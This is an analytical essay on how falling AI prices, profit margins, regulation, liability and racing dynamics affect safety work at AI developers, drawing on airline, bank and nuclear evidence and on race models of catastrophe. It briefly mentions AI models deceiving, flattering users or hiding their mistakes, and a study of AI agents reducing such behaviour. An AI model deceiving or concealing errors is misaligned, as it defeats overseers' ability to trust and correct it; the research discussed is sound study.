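| Developer's profit | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
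| Specialist's profit | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

Without a law, the specialist adds 0.25 regardless of what the developer does. If the developer did nothing, the product would be half as safe and earn half as much, so the developer contributes. A law that requires the specialist to bring the product's safety up to 0.40 removes this incentive. The developer can do nothing and still collect half the revenue, so the product ends up less safe than it was without the law.

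Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 has this effect in the example. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum backfires whenever each of the two gets a share of the revenue. A minimum above the level the two would have reached anyway can't backfire.

The last column shows why companies might welcome regulation. Each company gets only half the revenue from its own safety work, so each does less than would be best for the two together. They could both promise to do more, but the specialist moves last and would gain by breaking its promise. A law that binds both makes the promises credible, and both earn more.

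The Tsoy and Laufer papers differ on weak standards mainly because of two assumptions, one of which is when the deal is made. In Laufer's paper, the developer has already secured its share of the revenue when it decides how much safety work to do, so it can leave the work to the specialist without accepting a lower share. In Tsoy's paper, the developer negotiates its fee after that decision, and an agency that has to do more of the work itself will pay less for the model.

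The other difference is how businesses respond when the developer does less on safety. In Laufer's model, the specialist adds the same amount of safety whatever it receives, so without a law any cut by the developer reaches the final product. A legal minimum forces the specialist to make up part of the cut, which gives the developer a reason to do less. In Tsoy's model, the agencies already make up for any cut until they reach their own target, so a minimum below that target gives the developer no new reason to do less.

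A business that buys tokens month by month can renegotiate or leave when a model gets less safe, as in Tsoy's theory. One that has committed to several years of minimum spending is closer to Laufer's specialist, because it agreed to terms before knowing how safe the next model will be. Developers have recently been trying to sign such long-term contracts, which could make regulation more likely to backfire. A government can reduce that risk by placing requirements on the developer as well as on the businesses that adapt its model.

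### Who pays for accidents

Minimum standards work only for dangers that regulators have thought of. Liability, which makes a company pay for the harm it causes, gives the company a reason to look for dangers that regulators have missed. Liability can also cover outsiders, whom reputation protects poorly.

In an appendix, Tsoy finds that dividing existing liability between the developer and the agencies doesn't change how much anyone invests in safety, because the developer passes its share on through higher fees. New liability encourages safety work by making each accident more expensive, but it also reduces the profit that safety work protects. The first effect is larger when training can prevent most accidents. If most are unavoidable, liability may shrink the business so much that safety investment falls.

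How strongly liability deters a company also depends on its wealth, because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, and $50 million of safety work would prevent it. A company worth $1 billion expects to lose only 1% of that, or $10 million, so the work isn't worth its cost. A company worth $50 billion expects to lose $500 million and does the work. Thin margins could therefore weaken the incentive to prevent large disasters even where the law holds developers fully responsible, unless the law also requires them to carry insurance.

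### Safety requirements and new competitors

Safety requirements can also change how much competition there is. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Safety vs. Performance*, study an established company that has to meet a stricter safety standard than a new competitor. An established company may face a stricter standard because regulators often demand more of developers that use a lot of computing, and because the public is more likely to discover the failures of a product with millions of users.

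In their theory, each company has a fixed amount of training data and decides how much to use for performance and how much for safety. The two goals partly conflict, for instance when a user asks for dangerous information. The established company has to give up some performance to meet its safety standard, so a newcomer can outperform it with less data. If the newcomer has no safety standard, it needs only a finite amount of data to do this, even if the established company has unlimited data.

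The newcomer's advantage grows with the size of the established company's dataset. While that dataset is small, the newcomer has to match any increase in full. Once it is larger, by one estimate of how language models improve with data, the newcomer needs only an 8-fold increase to match a 16-fold increase by the established company. Eventually the established company gains so little from more data that the newcomer needs hardly any more to keep up.

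This advantage shrinks as the two standards get closer. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that halving the gap multiplies the data a newcomer needs by roughly 8, or by about 15 when the standards are already close. If governments set a looser standard for new companies, more competitors enter and prices fall, but some of those competitors win customers because they do less safety work. An equal standard removes that advantage but protects the established companies' margins.

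The analysis uses a simple statistical method in place of a real language model, and it leaves out prices, profits and the costs that fall more heavily on newcomers. A $10 million model test, for example, would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with sales of $10 billion but 10% from one with sales of $100 million. Exempting small companies would spare them this cost, but a small company can release an open-weight model just as dangerous as a large company's. Exempting models without dangerous capabilities would help many of the same newcomers with less risk to everyone else.

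## What the record shows about thin margins and safety spending

In theory, lower profits can lead a company to take less care, but how much less depends on who notices carelessness and who bears the consequences. Economists have measured the effect in airlines, banks and nuclear power, all of which have much longer safety records than AI.

### Airlines

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines between 1957 and 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin because an accident reduces profit in the year it happens. She also allowed for differences such as flight length and the dangers of flying in Alaska.

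When an airline's margin was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures, or one fewer accident in every 4 million flights. The effect is modest, roughly equal to one year of the industry-wide decline in accident rates, which were falling by about 7% a year anyway.

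Good managers may both make money and prevent accidents, so Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. This removes lasting differences in management, and the estimated effect became larger and more precise. Changes within an airline could still mislead her. For instance, a rushed expansion might both reduce profits and exhaust crews.

In this comparison, a margin 7.6 points higher was associated with about 19% fewer accidents at small airlines, 13% fewer at medium-sized ones and 5% fewer at large ones. The figure for large airlines could easily be due to chance. Rose suggests that the link may be weaker for large airlines because they can borrow more easily, or because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects airlines, gives them less freedom to skimp on safety.

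The US government stopped setting air fares in 1978 but kept its safety rules. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards, so price competition doesn't seem to have made flying more dangerous overall, even though less profitable airlines had more accidents.

Peter Madsen's later study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a more complicated pattern. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Managers may be most tempted to economise when a small saving would let them reach the goal. If so, an AI developer close to its first annual profit could face more pressure to cut safety work than one losing billions.

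### Banks

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tried to explain why US banks got into serious trouble in the 1980s after decades of stability. He thought competition had reduced their charter value, the future profits a bank would lose if it failed.

Suppose a bank's owners can earn a certain $4 million from safe loans. Risky loans would earn them $8 million with a probability of 80% and bankrupt the bank with a probability of 20%. Government insurance repays the depositors and charges every bank the same rate, however risky its loans are. If the bank fails, its owners lose only the charter value, V. Risky loans earn $6.4 million on average, or $2.4 million more than safe ones, so the owners prefer safe loans only if

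0.2 × V ≥ $2.4 million

which means that V has to be at least $12 million. If competition reduces V from $20 million to $10 million, the owners do better by gambling with other people's money.

Keeley's working paper *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* (1988) tests this idea on 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. According to Furlong and Kwan's *Sources of Bank Charter Value* (2006), charter values fell sharply in the 1970s and recovered only partly by the mid-1980s, and they tended to fall when states let banks open more branches. Keeley linked the decline to greater risk-taking.

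Keeley estimated charter value from the ratio of a bank's market value to its value in the accounts. *Charter Value, Tobin's Q and Bank Risk During the Subprime Financial Crisis* criticises this kind of measure because it rose in the 1990s while deregulation continued. The measure can rank banks by charter value but is a poor guide to the amount. The paper still agrees with Keeley's main idea, and blames a long decline in charter values for some of the risk-taking before the 2008 financial crisis.

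Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, disagree more fundamentally. They call the evidence "mixed" and argue that competition can make banks safer because it lowers the interest rates that borrowers pay. A builder who borrows at 5% can repay the loan by building ordinary houses. At 12%, the builder may have to try a project that pays very well but often fails, which makes the loan riskier for the bank.

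*Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd, De Nicolò and Al Jalal, 2006) tested both ideas on about 2,500 US banks and on banks in 134 countries. Banks in markets with fewer competitors earned higher profits but were more likely to fail. This is a correlation, though, and markets with few banks may be riskier for other reasons, such as dependence on one local industry.

The best evidence on cause and effect comes from the nineteenth century. Opening a national bank in a US town with more than 6,000 people required twice as much capital as in a smaller town, so new banks found it harder to enter towns just above that threshold in the 1880 census than towns just below it. Liberty Street Economics' *Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019) reports that lending grew about 20 percentage points less over ten years in the towns with the higher requirement. But banks in the towns with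 the lower requirement took more risk and failed more often in crises. Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022) conclude that competition can cause both growth and instability. Deposit insurance didn't exist then, so the effect Keeley described doesn't seem to depend on it.

Stricter supervision can weaken this effect. Furlong and Kwan's *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking* (2005) found that charter value did less to restrain US banks after the early 1990s, when regulators required more capital and intervened earlier in failing banks. A bank that has to keep more of its owners' money at stake has a reason to be careful even if it expects low profits.

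### Nuclear power

From the late 1990s, about half of US nuclear plants passed from price-regulated utilities to companies that sold electricity at market prices. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these plants with the ones that utilities kept, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved. Some policymakers had expected the new owners to neglect it.

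The plants that changed hands had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer sudden changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Their workers also received less radiation. Meanwhile, the plants increased their output by 10 percentage points, which one could have expected to cause more accidents.

Hausman thinks the reason is that a nuclear plant costs little to run once built, so the owner earns a large operating profit every hour it runs. A plant that produces 1,000 megawatts and earns $20 per megawatt-hour above its running costs loses $480,000 each day it is closed. A regulator who can close an unsafe plant therefore gives the owner a strong financial reason to keep it safe. Utilities had less reason to worry about closures, because regulators let them charge prices that covered their costs.

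In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) repeated part of the analysis after correcting what they saw as errors in the data and method. The improvement in emergency shutdowns became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in a 2019 *Comment*. But even if Lei and Tsai are right, they found that safety stayed about the same and did not get worse.

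Hausman cautions that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that an owner who expects to close a plant soon may skip repairs. She also says the results might not hold under a weaker regulator.

### What the three industries have in common with AI

Competition did the least damage where failures were easy to see and an inspector could stop the business from operating. A plane crash is public within hours, and a nuclear operator loses money as soon as the plant shuts down. A bank, by contrast, can make reckless loans for years while its accounts look excellent, and insured depositors have no reason to check on it.

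An AI model deleting a customer's files is more like the airline case, because the customer notices and complains. A model helping criminals or hiding its mistakes is more like the case of banks in the 1970s, because the harm may go unnoticed for a long time. AI developers also have no regulator with the FAA's long experience of inspecting airlines. On this evidence, price competition is more likely to weaken precautions against rare or hidden harms than those against ordinary errors.

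The term "profit margin" also means different things in these studies. The plants Hausman studied sold electricity at competitive prices but still earned a lot on each unit because their running costs were so low. Anthropic is in a similar position, with a high gross margin.

### What is known about safety spending at AI companies

No leading AI developer regularly publishes how many people work on safety, how much computing power they use or what the work costs. The figures reported from Anthropic's S-1 include total spending on computing and infrastructure but not spending on safety research. Outsiders therefore cannot compare AI developers' profit margins with their safety spending, as Rose compared airlines' margins with their accident rates.

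In July 2023, OpenAI announced in *Introducing Superalignment* a new team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing it had secured so far, over four years. This was less generous than it sounded, because the promise didn't include computing OpenAI acquired later. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing at the time and acquired another 900 during those four years, the team's 20 units would be 2% of the total.

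The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". His complaint was about the company's priorities, not low prices. *Fortune* then reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and never came close to providing the 20%. In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the number of people working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

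### Do richer developers have better safety practices?

Without spending figures, the best available comparison uses what companies say and do in public. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, asked seven experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

| Developer | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | What is known about its finances |
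|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 85% gross margin in early 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Gross margin below its own forecast |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Parent earns large profits from advertising |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | Large profits from advertising |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | Chinese developers often keep gross margins of 20% to 40% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | Earns money by renting out computers |
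| xAI | 0.65 | D | Part of SpaceX |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | Same estimate as for Z.ai |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Little public information |

The developer with the highest known margin comes first in the table and several that sell cheaply come near the bottom, as the pessimists would expect. But wealth doesn't determine the order, since Google and Meta would then be at the top. Meta can easily afford the safety practices of Anthropic, a much smaller company, but its score is half of Anthropic's. Alibaba and xAI also have wealthy parent companies.

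Anthropic's history is even harder to explain by margins. The company published its first safety framework in 2023, and its margin in 2024 was still −94%. It gave up the framework's most demanding promise in February 2026, after a year in which its margin reached about 40%.

The index can't show how the price war affected safety, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, before the big price cuts of July and August. Grades for OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai and DeepSeek had already fallen since the previous edition in December 2025, while Meta's had risen. Ten of the index's 37 indicators concern the information a company shares, so a company that does careful work in private may score lower than it deserves.

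Disclosure is a particular problem among developers of cheap open-weight models. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not published safety frameworks, and reviewers thought their ratings owed more to Chinese regulation than to the companies' own efforts. Z.ai did have some procedures for dealing with incidents, and Alibaba was more open than similar companies about how often its models misbehaved, but the reviewers found no progress at DeepSeek.

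DeepSeek has published some safety results. In a 2025 *Nature* article on R1, its researchers rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and said the company's separate system for checking conversations made it much safer. Someone who downloads the model has to set up such a system themselves.

Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of profit from that of nationality, age or leadership. Still, companies' priorities and their governments' requirements fit the pattern better than profit does. Safety work takes money, but the wealthiest developers have not been the most careful.

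### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is a test case for what can make even a relatively careful developer retreat from its safety commitments. The policy described levels of dangerous capability and the protection needed at each one. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a level before the protection was ready.

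Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 24, 2026, removed that commitment. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. The company will publish nonbinding goals for its safety work and grade its own progress. It will also publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and, in certain circumstances, give outside experts an almost complete version to review.

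Anthropic (2026) says it had expected to be able to tell when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but often couldn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. Slower studies were out of date by the time they finished. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act.

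Politics had also not gone as Anthropic had hoped. Governments were prioritising growth and competitiveness, and the US federal government had made little progress on AI safety. Finally, no single company could provide all the protection that the most dangerous models would need. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

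None of these reasons is about prices, and Anthropic says it put the previous level of safeguards in place at "reasonable costs". The timing also counts against price pressure, because OpenAI was still raising its prices two months later. Competition in capability is a better explanation. A pause would have let other developers overtake Anthropic, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, and that some of the four companies had made their promises depend on what competitors do.

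However, a company may not admit to every commercial motive, and the two kinds of competition are connected. When rivals match a model within weeks, its developer soon has to charge less for it. A three-month pause would therefore cost Anthropic more where models quickly become commodities.

Large profits can also make a voluntary pause less likely. A nuclear plant's profits encourage its owner to be careful because a regulator can take them away by closing the plant. But Anthropic decides for itself whether to pause, and the more it earns, the more it loses by stopping, so large profits can give it a reason to change its own rules.

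The index's reviewers call the changes a "moving goalpost" and want Anthropic to restore the promise. Anthropic could reply that it would have been worse to keep the promise on paper and define the later safeguards so loosely that it could always meet them. Its new policy is more honest in that respect, but it leaves outsiders no commitment they could use to make the company stop. Anthropic has kept changing the policy, which had reached version 3.4 by July 8.

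### Cheap models can make safety work cheaper

In reply to the worry about money, supporters of cheap AI make the good point that safety researchers buy tokens too. A team trying 1,000 ways of making a model more honest, at 5 million tokens each, would spend $50,000 if a million tokens cost $10, but only $2,500 if they cost $0.50.

AI can also do some of the safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, 2026), AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, in small open models. Their best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Progress on all ten was measurable, so an agent could try many methods and keep whichever scored best.

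Much of safety research has no such score. Somebody has to decide which problems matter and which experiments would reveal anything about them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by giving models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asking which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models and reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that two scored close to 50% and another scored below it.

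So far, cheap models save the most money on work that researchers already know how to measure. They help much less with choosing what to work on, which still depends on a few experienced people whose salaries don't fall when tokens get cheaper.

Cheaper tokens also make monitoring cheaper, but checks still take up a larger share of a cheap model's price. Suppose it costs $0.05 to check a million tokens of output for misuse. That is 0.5% of the price if a million tokens sell for $10, and 10% if they sell for $0.50. A developer in a price war would barely notice the cost on the expensive model but might well remove the check from the cheap one. If the cost of a given ability falls 13-fold in a year, the same check will cost less than half a cent, but attackers will also have better tools by then.

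Developers can spend these savings on anything. Cheaper tokens reduce the cost of building more capable models as well as the cost of alignment experiments, so a developer that divides its budget as before will do more of both, and safety work won't catch up with capabilities work.

### Money from governments and charities

Governments and charities can pay for safety research that benefits everyone, as they do for basic medical research, so safety work doesn't have to come out of developers' profits. The UK's AI Security Institute started the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, in July 2025 with £15 million, or about $20 million. Earlier that year, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical research on AI safety.

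These are small sums compared with what developers spend. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $49 million a day. The Alignment Project's initial funding would have covered about ten hours of that, and Open Philanthropy's about twenty hours.

The comparison makes outside funding look weaker than it is, because a lot of useful research needs far less computing than training a frontier model. Open-weight models help because a university can download one, examine its parameters and try to change its behaviour without asking permission. The Anthropic agents also did their experiments on small open models.

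Outside funding can't cover all safety work, though. A charity can't put a filter on a company's servers or monitor them for abuse, and it can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. METR, which depends on donations, could review Anthropic's risk report only because Anthropic gave it confidential material. Outside funding is most useful for independent checks and for research that others can copy, but developers still have to pay to protect the models they run.

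### When safety work is compulsory

Most of the evidence about AI companies comes from a period when they could decide how careful to be. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated a safety framework, according to Bengio and colleagues. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the latest index suggests this voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

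California, New York and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But writing a risk framework costs much less than following a strict one, and the Future of Life Institute found that some frameworks still lacked measurable thresholds or independent audits. Mistral, which is based in the European Union, came last in the institute's index, so strict law in a company's home region evidently doesn't guarantee good practice. However, some of the compliance deadlines had not yet passed when the reviewers collected their evidence.

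The United States has gone a little further with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

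Paying for an auditor puts none of the six at a disadvantage to the others. The accord should matter most for SpaceX's xAI, where the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Because the accord is not a law, the companies could still hire friendly auditors or ignore the auditors' findings.

It also leaves out many of the companies that make AI cheap. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot are not among the six. All five publish open-weight models, and four of them are among the six lowest scorers in the index. If audits delay the American companies or raise their costs, some customers may move to developers that have not agreed to them.

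Members of Congress have proposed three laws that would go further: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could test advanced models and block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions.

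A regulator with the power to block a release would bring AI closer to aviation and nuclear power, where the evidence that competition weakens safety is weakest. Careless developers would lose money when a release was blocked, and those with the highest margins would lose the most. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, whereas an inspector can close a nuclear plant at any time, and an American regulator may have no authority over a foreign model.

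## Whether cheap capability slows or speeds the race at the frontier

Even if a regulator can block a release, each company still decides how fast to build its next model. That decision depends partly on how much the model will earn, and cheap AI could lead companies to speed up or slow down.

One view is that cheap AI slows the race. If rivals match every advance within months, the company that made the advance can charge a high price only for those months, and investors who foresee this will fund less of the work. The opposite view is that cheap AI speeds up the race. If last year's capabilities earn almost nothing, a company can make money only from this year's, so it has to develop new capabilities faster.

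Suppose a new model costs $1 billion to train and earns $200 million a month until rivals match it. It is worth training if the lead lasts six months, since it earns $1.2 billion, but not if the lead lasts three months and it earns only $600 million. The decision also depends on what the company's current model earns. If that model still earns $100 million a month, replacing it adds only $600 million over a six-month lead, so the company waits. If rivals have already pushed the current model's profit to zero, the new model adds the full $1.2 billion and the company trains it.

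### Price wars and copying

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, build this comparison into a theory of industries with two firms. The firms are either level or one step apart. A firm that is level with its rival chooses a research effort of

n = √(h² + 2mv) − h

where v is the profit of a firm that is one step ahead, and h is the rate at which the firm behind catches up for free by copying. The intensity of competition, m, is 0.5 if level firms cooperate and split the leader's profit, and 1 if a price war leaves them with nothing. A higher m raises n, because a firm that earns nothing while level has more to gain by getting ahead. It has the opposite effect on a firm that is behind, since catching up only earns that firm a place in a price war.

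The table applies the theory to an industry where v is 0.5 and time runs in years.

| Average wait for a free copy | Share of time firms are level (price war) | Frontier advances per year, firms cooperating | Frontier advances per year, price war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying never happens | 17% | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 2 years | 35% | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 1 year | 56% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 6 months | 81% | 0.22 | 0.38 |
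| 3 months | 94% | 0.12 | 0.23 |

The two views are about different things. A price war between equally advanced firms speeds up the frontier in every row except the first. Faster copying also helps at first, because it keeps the firms level and competing, but once a lead lasts less than about a year, firms do so little research that progress slows. The turning point depends on the cost of research, which is arbitrary here, so the table doesn't show whether AI has passed it. In the theory, a leader also never pulls further ahead, whereas AI developers often replace their own best models.

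Aghion and colleagues tested the theory on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. Innovation rose with competition until profits after financing costs were about 5% of sales, then fell as competition increased further. The pattern held when the researchers isolated the effect of competition by using changes that came from privatisations and the opening of the European single market, which altered competition for reasons unrelated to innovation. Industries whose firms had similar technology innovated more and responded more strongly to competition.

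AI increasingly looks like one of those industries. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) finds that the frontier is getting more crowded and that customers are spreading their use over more developers, although each developer keeps its own strengths. Copying can also help the copiers make advances of their own. According to *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (2026), people set about 2.3 times as many new records in periods when they could see the best solutions so far. This finding supports the upper rows of the table better than the lower ones, where the difficulty is finding anyone to pay for the original advance.

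### What a lead is worth

An individual AI model keeps its lead only briefly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed models on OpenRouter, where customers can switch easily. The typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period, and about 96% within a year. Newer models from other developers took around four fifths of the lost share. Price competition explained almost none of the loss, so even during a price war these customers were mostly leaving for better models.

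Zhang and colleagues calculate that a model with a 60% margin must reach annual sales of 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost by the time it is about a month old. A model that cost $500 million to develop would need sales of roughly $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year. If rivals caught up faster, it would need higher sales, as the first view predicts.

A company's lead in capability outlasts any one of its models, because the company carries its data, methods and software into the next version. After a release puts a developer ahead, its lead shrinks by about 40% to 50% over the next year. An investor might therefore finance the company even if they would never finance a single short-lived model.

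Zhang and colleagues even conclude that developers invest too little in new models, because much of the benefit goes to customers. This conclusion is about the market for tokens, and it could easily reverse if each new model also brought some risk of disaster.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the usual theory of how a race makes AI less safe. In its model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so e measures how much a team minds losing.

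Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. The second team can win only if its safety is lower than s − Δ, where s is the leader's safety. Winning that way is worth at most s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore stop the second team from trying if

s ≤ Δ ÷ e

and it chooses the highest level of safety that meets this condition, up to a maximum of 1.

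If the leader's capability is 0.9, the second team's is 0.7 and e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The leader wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster. The second team could have won by cutting its safety to just under 0.2, but winning that way would have been worth no more to it than losing.

Extra competitors make this worse because they narrow the gap between the top two teams. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1 and e is still 0.5, the average chance of disaster is 42% with two teams, 53% with three, 67% with five and 82% with ten.

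Cheap capability changes both numbers in the formula. Distillation and open weights let followers get closer to the leader, which reduces Δ, the gap between the teams. If Δ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader's safety drops from 0.4 to 0.2. But a company has less reason to mind losing if it will soon have much the same product as the winner, and this reduces e. If e halves as well, safety returns to 0.4. Cheap AI therefore makes this race safer only if it reduces e by a larger proportion than Δ.

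Firms could reduce that advantage deliberately. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits. If the firms pledge half and value the gifts as highly as their own earnings, e halves and the leader's safety in the example doubles to 0.8. The pledge has no effect if they place no value on the gifts.

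This theory leaves out customers, prices and budgets. Each team makes a single choice, so it can't notice that a rival is speeding up and respond.

### What cheaper computing does

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, add the cost of computing. Each company buys computing and divides it between performance and safety:

performance = B × (computing for performance)^β

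safety = A × (computing for safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here safety means the odds against the company causing a disaster, so a safety of 9 is a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the company is, and α and β measure how fast results improve with each kind of computing. The important constant is θ, which is high if more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

A company that doubles both kinds of computing multiplies its safety by 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the company starts with a 10% chance of disaster.

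| θ | Safety after doubling all computing | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.7 | 8.5% |
| 1.0 | 9.0 | 10.0% |
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 11.7% |

Companies in a race choose how much to buy in response to one another, so they needn't double both amounts when the price of computing halves. Even so, Jensen and colleagues found the same dividing line when they computed the companies' best choices. When the companies are identical, more expensive computing makes AI safer if θ is greater than α ÷ β, and less safe if θ is lower. They checked this for many sets of values but did not prove it.

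Cheaper computing is therefore dangerous if each gain in capability makes safety harder by more than extra safety research can offset. If safety research keeps pace, cheaper computing lets every company buy more capability and more safety, and end up safer. Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. The 2023 paper mentions one early study in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as models grew, but chatbots of that period are weak evidence about systems that can attack computer networks.

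By contrast, a small discount for a single company can lower safety, because it pressures the others to cut corners. A large enough discount gives that company such a large advantage in the race that it has room to be very careful. Falling token prices give no company such an advantage, because they are available to every buyer.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. In the model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts some of those resources from safety to speed. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the number of firms. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, but above a critical number of firms they make it more dangerous.

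Above that number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose AGI would be worth $10 billion to the winner, a disaster would cost every firm $30 billion, and the chance of disaster is 30%. On average, the winner gains $7 billion from AGI and loses $9 billion to disaster, a net loss of $2 billion. But a firm that drops out while a rival wins expects to lose the full $9 billion. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it takes part, so the firm may as well try to win.

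Cheap capability affects the race mainly by changing how many firms can compete. If distillation and cheaper training let ten companies compete at the frontier where three did before, the race gets more dangerous, even if the new companies are no more reckless than the first three.

### How much the prize matters

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the reasons companies go faster than they would if they decided together. The paper follows three companies from the point where AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its computing to devote to making models more capable. Finishing early improves its chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three.

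Going slower gives safety research time to catch up. A lab accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the total danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, r the monthly interest rate, κ the advantage from a month's head start and π the prize's share of the whole industry's value. The total danger, H, adds up the risk at every moment along the way, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). With Gan's figures, a month's delay has to lower H by about 0.083, which would bring a 75% chance of catastrophe down to about 73%. Interest accounts for 0.0025 of this. Another 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger it adds. The other 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. If the labs decided together, they would accept the delay for a reduction of just 0.0025.

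| Scenario | Computing spent on capability | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Same, but a head start counts half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Same, but a head start counts for nothing | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| One rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

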